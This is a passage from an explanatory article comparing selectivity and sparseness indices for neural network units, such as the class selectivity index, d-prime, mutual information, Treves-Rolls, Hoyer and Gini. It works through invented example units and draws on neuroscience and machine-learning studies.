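# Selectivity and sparseness measures for neural network units, and where they disagree

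## What it means for a unit to be selective

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small computing elements, called units, arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers and outputs one number, and a training algorithm adjusts the units on example data until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. To find out what a unit does, researchers usually run many inputs through the network and note which ones make that unit's output large. If only a few inputs do, or only inputs of one kind, they call the unit selective. The word comes from neuroscience, where it describes cells that fire for one face or building and stay nearly quiet for everything else.

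Several formulas measure selectivity, and they can give very different results for the same unit. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) found this in AlexNet, an image classifier. Some of the disagreement comes from the arithmetic, but much of it arises because "selectivity" refers to at least four different properties. This affects how to interpret current research. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons which recur across independently trained models become more selective as the models grow, and the meaning of that result depends on which property was measured.

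### Units and activations

A unit is anything in a network that yields one number per input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) allow a unit to be any scalar function of the network's inputs. Their examples include a single neuron, a channel of a convolutional network and a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The number a unit yields for an input is its activation, or response, on that input.

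An ordinary neuron computes its activation in two steps. It takes a weighted sum z of the outputs of the layer before it, and then passes z through a fixed nonlinear function. The commonest choice in image networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU leaves a sum of 3 unchanged and turns a sum of −3 into 0, so activations are never negative and many are exactly zero. In an untrained network about half are zero, because random weights produce positive and negative sums about equally often. Training makes the share of zeros much higher. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) followed the language model T5-Base through training and found that the share of non-zero activations fell from around 50% to an average of 2.7% across its layers. A few always-active neurons among thousands of dead ones could produce the same average, so Li, You and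 colleagues also checked neurons individually. On 409,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), every neuron in the first layer of a trained T5 fired at least occasionally, and about 93.5% fired on less than a tenth of the tokens. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured about 93% zeros in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter language model that squares the output of its ReLU. If "selective" only means "responds to few inputs", a typical ReLU neuron in a trained language model is selective regardless of which inputs it responds to.

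Exact zeros give "does not respond" an obvious meaning, but not every network has them. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), ReLU and its variants remain dominant in convolutional networks, while large language models tend to use smoother functions such as GELU. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so a negative input gives a small negative output. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that activations in current models are often close to zero without being zero. For such units, researchers have to choose the threshold above which a unit counts as responding.

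### From a feature map to one number

A convolutional network slides the same small filter over every position of an image, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. Its values are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. Researchers usually treat the whole map as one unit, so they have to reduce it to a single number. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) averages over all positions. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that automatically labels units in words, also takes the mean but allows any other function that returns one number. The main alternative to the mean is the maximum.

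Whether a unit's response is summarized by the mean or the maximum of its activation map can change which image appears to be the stronger stimulus. Suppose one image produces a 4 × 4 map with a single cell at 16 and fifteen cells at 0, while a second image produces a map with 2 in every cell. The second image has the higher mean (2 versus 1), but the first has the higher maximum (16 versus 2).

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) compares ways of summarising a unit's activation map as a single number in ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random image showing a concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. For "airplane" in the 2nd layer, the maximum scored 0.716, while averaging the maxima of small windows scored 0.818. In the 16th layer both scored about 0.99, and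 the plain mean did poorly. A likely reason is that early filters pick up textures and edges spread across the picture, while late ones pick up objects that fill only part of it. A convolutional unit's selectivity score depends partly on the summary used, so studies that use different summaries do not measure quite the same thing.

### The response matrix

Once each unit has one activation value per input, the values fit in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* (Dong, Liu and Hu, 2017) arranges brain recordings this way, with 806 rows for images and 674 columns for neurons from two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area late in the visual pathway.

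Tables for networks can be much longer. Gale and colleagues used the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, out of roughly 1.3 million in ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 classes. For a layer of 4,096 units, a complete table would have nearly three billion cells. In one of the columns they examined, 596,734 entries (about 83%) are zero.

A column contains all the test results for one unit, and the unit's selectivity is a property of that column. A row shows how one input's effect is distributed across many units. Rows can also be sparse, but this is a different property from selectivity, and a table can have one without much of the other.

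Most selectivity measures also need a class label for each row, which is the category, such as "Monarch butterfly", that the dataset's makers assigned to the image. People decide how broad these categories are, independently of the network, and their choice affects how selective a unit appears. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical neuron is active on only the first three. With the same activations, it matches the label "pet" perfectly, but under "dog" one of its three active pictures is a mistake, and under "animal" it makes no mistakes but misses half the class.

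### Four questions in one word

That example already pulls apart some of what people mean by "selective". The full set of questions is:

1. Does the unit respond to few inputs?
2. Do those inputs share a label?
3. Does the unit respond to all the inputs with that label?
4. How far does its response rise above its usual level?

Counting the pictures a neuron responds to doesn't require labels for them. Neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, respond on average to 1–3% of the pictures shown, according to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, patients saw about 105 pictures per screening session, and the neurons that responded to any picture responded to a median of two. A neuron with a count of two may have responded to two photographs of the same actor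 or to a shoe and a lake, and distinguishing these cases requires labels.

When inputs have class labels, it is easy to confuse the share of a unit's active inputs that belong to a class with the share of the class that activates the unit. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) reports on a neuron that CLIP-Dissect had labelled "dresser". The neuron reached at least 80% of its maximum activation on 95% of the dresser images but also on 66% of all other images, so a strong response from it is very weak evidence of a dresser.

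The reverse failure, in which a unit stays inactive on inputs that should activate it, is harder to notice because researchers mostly look at the inputs that do activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for it in sparse autoencoder features from a language model. They gave a second language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that looked clearly interpretable from their activating texts, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts and 23 to no more than a fifth. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, found 79% of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from real activating examples, compared with 83% of genuine ones, so poor imitations do not explain the misses. The 82 features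 are a modest 6% of the total, but this may be an underestimate because the method excluded rare features and those that stopped activating when their texts were shortened, and the remaining features may be simpler.

The remaining question is how large the rise in activity is. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a hippocampal neuron that fired about once every two seconds on average, with 45% of all its spikes in the session coming in response to a picture of Stonehenge, a large rise from a low level. The "dresser" neuron is near its maximum for two thirds of unrelated images, which leaves it little room to rise. "Usual level" is vague because it could be the mean over all inputs, the mean over the other classes, or the activity when nothing is on the screen. One can also report the rise as a difference or as a ratio. A unit that goes from 5 to 10 and a unit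 that goes from 100 to 105 show the same difference, but the first has doubled and the second has risen by only 5%.

### From brain recordings to whole training sets

Neuroscientists designed indices of this kind for short experiments. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, 2021) reanalyses recordings from monkey cortex, including sets with 8, 110, 200 and 540 stimuli per neuron. Some newer experiments use more, such as the 2,250 natural images in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, but a brain recording still ends when the animal or patient tires. A network can process every image in its training set. A unit that responds to one image in a thousand has about a 90% chance of staying silent through a random sample of 100, in which case the experimenter will probably classify it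 as unresponsive. Across all of ImageNet, the same unit responds to about 1,300 images, enough for the experimenter to examine what they have in common and which similar images don't activate it.

Morcos and colleagues modelled their class selectivity index on indices from neuroscience and applied it to networks trained on image datasets, including ImageNet. A formula that worked acceptably on 100 pictures may not measure the same thing on a million.

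### Five example units

Five invented units, simple enough to work through by hand, illustrate the differences. The test set has 100 images, 10 in each of 10 classes. This is a realistic size for a brain experiment. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (Reber, Bausch and colleagues, 2019) used the same number of images and categories while recording from 4,917 units in patients.

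- Unit A gives 10 to every image of class 1 and 0 to the rest.
- Unit B gives 10 to a single image of class 1 and 0 to the rest.
- Unit C gives 10 to every image of classes 1 and 2 and 0 to the rest.
- Unit D gives 10 to one image of each class and 0 to the rest.
- Unit E gives 10 to every image of class 1 and 5 to everything else.

Here is their response matrix, with identical rows merged. The "first" image of a class is whichever one B or D responds to.

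| Images | Number of rows | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, first image | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Class 1, other images | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Class 2, first image | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Class 2, other images | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Classes 3–10, first image of each | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Classes 3–10, other images | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

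All five units have the same maximum activation, and each reaches it on at least one image of class 1. A is the textbook case of a selective unit, but B responds to fewer images than any other unit: only a tenth of class 1, and nothing outside it. C looks less pure than A, but if class 1 is "dog" and class 2 is "cat", C would look pure in a dataset that labels both "pet". D is active on as many images as A, and just as strongly, but each of those images comes from a different class. E responds to every image, so by a count of responses it is the least selective unit possible, yet any threshold between 5 and 10 lets it separate class 1 from the other classes as cleanly as A does.

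Which of the five is the most selective, and in what order would you put the other four?

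## The class selectivity index and other comparisons of mean responses

By the class selectivity index (CSI), A and B tie for first place with the maximum score of 1. C follows with 0.80, E gets 0.33 and D gets 0. Morcos and colleagues compute the index in four steps:

1. Take the feature map's mean for each image.
2. Average those values over the test images of each class.
3. Take the highest class mean, μ_max.
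4. Average the means of all the other classes, μ_−max, and compare the two:

CSI = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Unit C has a mean response of 10 for classes 1 and 2 and 0 for the other eight. Taking one of the tied classes as the maximum gives μ_max = 10. The remaining nine classes, which include the other tied class, average 10/9, or about 1.11, so the score is 8.89/11.11 = 0.80.

Dividing by the sum makes the index independent of the unit's scale, since doubling every activation doubles both the numerator and the denominator. If activations are never negative, the index lies between 0 (every class has the same mean) and 1 (all classes but one have a mean of zero). At a score of s, the highest class mean is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times the mean of the other classes, so 0.33 corresponds to a factor of 2, 0.5 to a factor of 3 and 0.9 to a factor of 19. A unit that never responds gives 0/0,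 which Morcos and colleagues count as 0.

Gale and colleagues use the same formula under the name class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS. They average over all images outside the favourite class, which gives the same number as averaging the means of the other classes when all classes are the same size.

### Contrast indices in neuroscience

Morcos and colleagues cite models for their formula going back to a 1982 study of direction-sensitive cells in monkey visual cortex. A close relative still in use is the face selectivity index, which compares a cell's mean response to faces with its mean response to other objects:

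FSI = (R_face − R_object) / (R_face + R_object)

A cell that responds twice as strongly to faces as to other objects has an index of (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or one third. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas* uses this value as the cut-off for calling a network unit face-selective, with 50 faces and 50 other objects as stimuli. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* requires only a 30% stronger response, which is an index of 0.13. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, picked out the 126 most face-selective units in one layer of AlexNet. These units had indices from 0.23 to 0.46, so the weakest would pass the looser cut-off but fail the stricter one.

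Neuroscientists often subtract a baseline before they compute the index, which can change the score substantially. In the study with 50 faces, the baseline is the unit's response to a blank image. Suppose unit E gives 5 to a blank image, as it does to everything outside class 1. After subtraction its means are 5 and 0, and its score rises from 0.33 to 1. Subtraction also makes some responses negative, which can push the ratio outside its normal range. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* handles this by assigning 1 to cells that respond above baseline to faces and below it to objects, and −1 to cells with the opposite pattern. Morcos and colleagues subtract no baseline and rely on ReLU to keep activations non-negative, so their index does not apply directly to units with signed activations.

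### What a class mean hides

For class 1, unit A has a mean of 10 and unit B a mean of 1, but both have a mean of 0 for the other classes, so both score 1, since (10 − 0)/(10 + 0) = (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1. B gets this score even though it doesn't respond to nine in ten of the images in class 1. Any unit that is active for only one image, as B is, scores 1, because the class containing that image has a positive mean and every other class has a mean of 0. Gale and colleagues make the same point with an invented unit that responds to one image out of a class of 100.

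Unit E shows the opposite error. It separates class 1 from the rest as well as A does, but its constant floor of 5 raises both means, which lowers the score to 0.33. A higher floor would lower it further. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit with a high floor that responds slightly more to every member of one class than to anything else, and it scored 0.06.

The index also becomes less sensitive to additional preferred classes as the total number of classes grows. Unit C responds equally to two classes and scores 0.80 instead of 1, because the second class makes up a ninth of the comparison group. With 1,000 classes, the second class would make up only 1/999 of that group, and C would score 0.998. A unit that responded equally to 100 of the 1,000 classes, and to nothing else, would still score 0.82.

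Gale and colleagues found roughly this in AlexNet. In layer fc6, the index averaged 0.844 for each unit's top class and 0.821 for its second-ranked class. One unit in the next layer scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. On an ImageNet network, a CSI of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a unit prefers one class in particular, because it shows only that the unit's mean response to its top class is far above the average for the others.

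### Information about several classes

Morcos and colleagues also acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low CSI. For example, a "staircase" unit might output 1 for every image of class 1, 2 for every image of class 2 and so on up to 10. Its activation identifies the class exactly. But its highest class mean is 10 and the others average 5, so its CSI is 0.33, the same as E's.

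Mutual information credits such a unit. It measures how much an observer's uncertainty about the class falls, on average, when the observer learns the activation:

I = H(class) − H(class | activation)

Here H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. For ten equally common classes, H(class) is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Unit A's activation is 10 for a tenth of the images, and the class is then certain. Its activation is 0 for the other nine tenths, which leaves nine equally likely classes, or 3.17 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.85 bits, so A supplies 0.47 bits. E supplies exactly as much, because the measure depends on whether its two values differ and not on their size. C supplies 0.72 bits, more than A, because it splits the classes more evenly. B supplies only 0.03 bits, D supplies none, and the staircase unit supplies all 3.32.

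Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation substantially lowered CSI but raised mutual information. This widely used training aid rescales each feature map's values, over a batch of images, to a standard mean and spread. They trained 11-layer convolutional networks with and without it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A large share of the feature maps in the networks without batch normalisation had a high CSI. They conclude that batch normalisation discourages maps that concentrate on one class and encourages maps that carry information about several.

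That may well be right, but unit B suggests another explanation. A map that hardly ever responds tends to have a high CSI and low mutual information. If batch normalisation merely keeps maps from going nearly silent, CSI will fall and mutual information will rise even if no map has switched from responding to one class to responding to several. This is plausible, because the networks without batch normalisation did contain dead maps. Someone who had seen only the CSI results would have concluded that the units had become less informative, when they had become more informative.

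The CSI and mutual information were generally poor predictors of how much a network depends on a unit. Morcos and colleagues fixed each unit's output at zero in turn and measured how much the network's error increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's CSI and this increase was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so zeroing more selective feature maps tended to increase the error less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers.

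### The bias from picking the best class

The class for a face selectivity index is chosen in advance, whereas CSI uses whichever class has the highest mean response. Even if a unit's responses are unrelated to the classes, some class will have the highest mean by chance, so the unit's expected CSI is above zero.

How far above depends on the number of images per class. Gale and colleagues found that exponential-type curves describe the activations of one AlexNet unit better than a bell curve does, so let a unit's responses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, unrelated to class. The standard deviation is then also 1, and the mean over n images has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Treat the class means as normally distributed. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so with 1,000 classes μ_max is about 1 + 3.24/√n, while μ_−max stays close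 to 1:

expected CSI ≈ (3.24/√n) / (2 + 3.24/√n)

This comes to 0.34 with 10 images per class, 0.19 with 50 and 0.05 with 1,000. The figure for 10 images is somewhat too low because averages of only ten exponential values still have a long upper tail. Allowing for that gives about 0.40. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the bias there is not negligible. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 1,000 test images per class, the bias is only about 0.02.

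The problem is much worse for sparse units. Suppose a unit gives 10 to a random 1% of images and 0 to the rest. With 50 images per class, the average class contains 0.5 images that activate the unit, but the class with the most, out of 1,000, usually contains four. The expected CSI is then about 0.77, even though the unit carries no class information. Small samples also arise during training. In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks to raise or lower CSI, which they computed on one small batch of images at a time. They used the whole test set for their reported analyses.

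Neuroscientists have run into the same problem with orientation tuning, where the "classes" are the angles of a bar or grating. In a commentary on *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, Tzvetanov (2016) credits Mazurek and colleagues with showing that the usual indices, which he calls "infamous", can be high even for untuned cells.

The standard remedy is a label-shuffling test. The researcher keeps the unit's activations, shuffles the class labels, and recomputes the index, including the choice of the best class. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* uses this test for an index that compares the best of a set of faces with the worst. Picking both extremes lets chance inflate the index, but it inflates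 the shuffled scores in the same way, so the comparison is fair.

On the example units, the test distinguishes A from B, which both have a CSI of 1. Shuffling usually puts two or three of A's ten active images into the same class, which gives a CSI of 0.38 or 0.59. The chance that all ten land in the same class is less than one in a trillion, so A's score is clearly not due to chance. B scores 1 in every shuffle and therefore fails the test, while E passes as easily as A.

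The p-value does not measure how selective a unit is, however, because with enough images even a slight preference becomes significant. Testing many units also produces false positives. At a 5% significance level, a layer of 4,096 unselective units would yield about 200. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) tests the mutual information of units in a trained network using 10,000 shuffles per unit, with a correction that limits the chance of even one false positive among all the units to 1%.

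Another solution is to choose a unit's preferred class using one half of the data and compute the index on the other half. *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons* uses even-numbered trials to choose each cell's preferred orientation and odd-numbered trials to score it. An untuned cell then has an expected score of 0, and negative scores can occur.

Confidence intervals from resampling would not identify the problem with unit B, because every resample that includes its active image gives a value of exactly 1, so the interval has zero width. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action, correction, and learning* excludes estimates with wide intervals and estimates where total activity is very low, and only a rule of the second kind could exclude B.

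### d-prime: dividing by the spread

CSI uses nothing but means. *Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain* points out that an index of this kind takes no account of how much the responses vary, and sets d-prime beside it. In the version that Shi and colleagues use for face cells, d-prime is

d′ = (μ_face − μ_object) / √(½(σ²_face + σ²_object))

where σ² is the variance of the responses within each group. A d-prime of 1 means that the two averages lie one typical standard deviation apart.

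For the example units, the two groups are class 1 and everything else. B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 in class 1, and no variation elsewhere, so its d-prime is 1/√4.5 = 0.47. A has no variation in either group, so its d-prime is infinite. E's is also infinite, because its constant floor cancels in the subtraction and adds nothing to the spread. C's is 4. D-prime thus corrects CSI's errors on both B and E, but it discards the size of the response. For example, a unit that goes from 5.0 to 5.1 without any variation also has an infinite d-prime.

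Low values of d-prime mean very little separation. Shi and colleagues counted cells with a d-prime of at least 0.2 as face-selective, which included 54.5% of the 310 visually responsive cells in one face area. If responses were normally distributed, a cell at this cut-off would respond more to a random face than to a random object only about 56% of the time. Best-class bias also affects d-prime. With 1,000 classes of 50 images, the exponential unit described above would reach a d-prime of about 0.4 by chance for its highest-scoring class.

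A published formula for d-prime is also worth checking before use, because at least two papers contain what are presumably misprints. A study of human visual cortex prints a minus sign between the two variances, and *Anterior cingulate cortex provides the neural substrates for feedback-driven iteration of decision and value representation* omits the square root from what it calls a pooled standard deviation.

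### Comparisons with the maximum

The depth-of-selectivity index compares all responses with the largest one:

S = (n − Σ rᵢ/r_max) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of conditions and rᵢ is the mean response to condition i. S is 0 if all responses are equal and 1 if only one condition produces any response. *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* applies S to the units of a simulated network and traces it to work by Moody and colleagues on direction tuning.

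When the conditions are classes, the formula reduces to S = 1 − μ_−max/μ_max, so CSI = S/(2 − S) and the two indices always rank units in the same order. Their values differ, however. A unit whose mean response to the class it responds to most is twice its mean response to the others has an S of 0.50 and a CSI of 0.33. Work on orientation selectivity has the same discrepancy. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* divides by the preferred response alone, while other studies divide by the sum.

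When the conditions are single images, S no longer depends on classes. B then scores 1, A and D both score 0.91, and E scores 0.45. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* (Bougou, Vanhoyland and colleagues, 2024) reports this version of S and d-prime for the same recording sites, on four electrode arrays in human visual cortex, using 54 images. For arrays 1 to 4, the median S was 0.69, 0.62, 0.86 and 0.70, and the median d-prime was 1.76, 2.06, 1.98 and 2.73. Array 2 had the lowest median S but the second-highest median d-prime. Its sites responded to a wider range of images, but apparently with less variation from trial to trial relative to the differences between images.

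A cruder contrast subtracts the lowest mean from the highest and divides by the highest. *Visual response of ventrolateral prefrontal neurons and their behavior-related modulation* calls this the depth of tuning and reports it together with S. The depth of tuning reaches its maximum of 1 when any class has a mean of zero, regardless of how the unit responds to the other classes. A unit with a mean response of 10 to nine classes and 0 to the tenth scores 1, although its CSI is 0.06. This saturation is likely to be common in ReLU units when there are many classes.

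In *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*, Deshpande (2026) applies this contrast to a network that finds the names of people, places and organisations in text. The units scored between 0.44 and 0.83, which Deshpande interprets as specialisation in particular kinds of name. But a unit that responded equally to people and organisations, and 17% as strongly to places, would also score 0.83. The scores therefore show that each unit responds differently to at least one kind of name, but not that it responds to only one.

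A selectivity index can use entropy instead of comparing two means. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides each class mean by the sum of all of them, treats the results as probabilities, and subtracts their entropy, as a fraction of its maximum, from 1. This index uses all ten class means, but a constant floor lowers it sharply, and E drops to 0.01.

The table gives all these scores for the example units. The two contrasts and the entropy index use class means, and d-prime compares the favourite class with all other images.

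| Unit | CSI | Depth of selectivity | Max minus min | Entropy index | d-prime | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.47 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.70 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.47 |
| Staircase | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 2.74 | 3.32 |

### Another index with the same name

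Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, also define a "class selectivity index", but theirs does not use class means. They collect the images that activate a neuron most, up to 100 of them and only those above 70% of its maximum. Then they count how many classes it takes to account for a preset share of the total activation in that collection. With N images and M classes, the index is

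γ = (N − M) / (N − 1)

Unit A has ten such images, all from one class, and scores 1. Unit E also scores 1, because its responses of 5 fall below the 70% threshold and are excluded. Unit B has only one such image, so its score is 0/0.

With this index, Rafegas and colleagues found highly selective neurons even in the early layers of an ImageNet classifier, including one for digital clocks in the second of its five convolutional layers. But a neuron still scores 0.91 when ten of the classes among its top 100 images are needed to reach the preset share. On the index of Morcos and colleagues, 0.91 would mean that the neuron's mean activation for its most activating class is about 21 times its mean activation for the other classes.

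## Treves-Rolls, Hoyer and Gini: sparseness without class labels

A formula that doesn't use class labels is computed only from the numbers in a unit's column of the response matrix. It can measure how uneven those numbers are, a property researchers call lifetime sparseness, but not which inputs produced the large ones. Units A and D always get the same score because their columns hold the same hundred numbers in a different order.

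Three formulas for lifetime sparseness are common. Each takes n responses, r₁ to rₙ, none of them negative. Treves-Rolls sparseness compares the square of the mean response with the mean of the squared responses:

a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

S is 0 when all responses are equal (a = 1) and 1 when only one response is above zero (a = 1/n). Unit A has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 10, so a = 0.1 and S = 0.9/0.99 = 0.91. Unit E has a mean of 5.5 and a mean square of 32.5, so a = 0.93 and S = 0.07.

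Hoyer sparseness divides the sum of the responses by their Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares:

H = (√n − Σrᵢ/√(Σrᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

For A, the sum is 100 and the length is 31.6, so the ratio is 3.16 and the score is (10 − 3.16)/9 = 0.76. For E, the ratio is 550/57.0 = 9.65 and the score is 0.04. *DeepHoyer* (2019) uses relatives of this measure as training penalties to produce sparser networks. It traces the measure's endpoints to early work on matrix factorisation, where researchers agreed that a vector with one non-zero entry should score 1 and a vector of equal entries should score 0.

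The Gini index comes from the study of unequal wealth. It sorts the responses from smallest to largest and weights each by its rank k:

G = Σ(2k − n − 1)r₍ₖ₎ / (nΣrᵢ)

Among 100 responses, the weights run from −99 for the smallest to +99 for the largest. G is also twice the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total activation that comes from the weakest 10% of inputs, the weakest 20% and so on. If a unit has only two response levels, G is the share of inputs at the lower level minus the share of activation they supply. For A that is 90% − 0% = 0.90. E's weaker inputs are also 90% of the total, but they supply 450 of its 550 units of activation, or 82%, so E scores 0.08. *Low Rank Optimization for Efficient Deep Learning* (2023) notes that the highest possible Gini index for n responses is 1 − 1/n.

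| Unit | Treves-Rolls (S) | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Staircase | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

All three measures rank these units in the same order. B comes first because it responds to a single image, and E comes last because it responds to every image.

Researchers now use these formulas on neural networks. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) computes a Hoyer score for each hidden neuron from its activations on all samples. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) applies both Hoyer and Gini to the last hidden state of a language model, but across units rather than inputs. It takes absolute values first because the activations can be negative. If a researcher also took absolute values when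 scoring a single unit across inputs, a unit that gave −10 to class 1 and 0 to everything else would get the same score as A.

### A scale that runs in both directions

Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, reported *a* itself, so on their scale a small number means a sparse response. For a unit that is either fully on or fully off, *a* is the share of inputs that switch it on, which is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for C. Rolls and Tovee recorded face-selective neurons in the temporal cortex of two macaques, using 23 faces and 45 other images, and found an average *a* of 0.65. They also liked the measure because it appears in theoretical work on how many memories a network can store.

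Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), reversed the Treves-Rolls scale and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, calling the result S. They recorded 61 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two macaques, using as inputs the frames of short films that imitated an eye moving over a natural scene. S averaged 41% when the film covered only the patch of the visual field that drives the neuron directly, and 62% when the film was four times as wide.

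Vinje and Gallant calculated these percentages by treating each frame, which lasted about 14 milliseconds, as a separate input. Many neurons fired briefly after each simulated eye movement and then quietened. When the responses were averaged within each fixation, the two figures fell to 23% and 45%. Sparseness still increased with film size, but its level depended heavily on what counted as one input.

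Both directions of the scale are still in use. *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex* uses nine stimuli and a scale from 1.0 down to 0.11, with smaller values meaning sharper selectivity. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) uses the reversed and stretched form and calls it the Treves-Rolls index. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* reverses the scale but doesn't stretch it, so its score is 1 − a. Stretching raises a score by only 1% with 100 inputs, but by 12.5% with nine. The direction matters far more, because a "sparseness of 0.9" can describe a unit that responds to a tenth of its inputs or one that responds to nearly all of them. The only safe way to tell is to check what the formula gives for a uniform response.

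### Subtracting the floor

Some laboratories subtract a unit's lowest response from all its responses before applying the formula. This can change a score more than any other choice described so far in this section. After the subtraction, unit E's responses are half the size of unit A's, and E's Treves-Rolls score rises from 0.07 to 0.91, its Hoyer score from 0.04 to 0.76, and its Gini index from 0.08 to 0.90.

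Rolls and Tovee measured the effect of a similar step on real neurons. They subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate (its rate before a picture appears) and set any negative results to zero. The average a fell from 0.65 to 0.33, which is a rise from 0.36 to 0.68 on Vinje and Gallant's scale. They still gave more weight to the figure without subtraction, because in models of memory the absolute firing rate at each synapse determines the storage capacity. For neurons that fire below their spontaneous rate for some pictures, they suggested measuring changes from the lowest rate instead.

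*Topological Reorganization of Odor Representations in the Olfactory Bulb* sets negative responses to zero and then applies Vinje and Gallant's formula, while *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* applies it to firing rates. Scores from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare even when the papers use the same formula.

Subtracting the minimum also makes the score sensitive to a single input. If one image outside class 1 gave E a response of 0 instead of 5, the minimum would be 0 and E would score 0.08 instead of 0.91. The more inputs a researcher tests, the more likely it is that one of them will do this. Like d-prime, the subtraction ignores the size of the rise, so a unit that goes from 5.0 to 5.1 for class 1 also scores 0.91. Subtraction seldom makes a difference in ReLU networks, because one input that leaves the unit at exactly zero makes the minimum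 zero. It matters more for brain recordings and for units whose responses never reach zero.

A floor also means that a can't be read as "the share of inputs that the unit responds to". E has an a of 0.93, but with a threshold of 7 it would count as responding to 10% of images. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) raises the same objection, saying that the original measure "can be very misleading" about neurons that are not strictly on or off. It adds that an average can hide large differences between neurons. In the medial temporal lobe, the most common values of a were below 0.1, but there was a second peak close to 1, probably from a different type of cell. The average can therefore be high even when most neurons are nearly silent.

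The two approaches sometimes agree. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* varied the size of a model's hidden layer from 2 to 2,048 units and found that larger layers tended to be sparser, whether sparseness was measured with a threshold or with the Treves-Rolls index.

### Treves-Rolls and Hoyer are the same ranking

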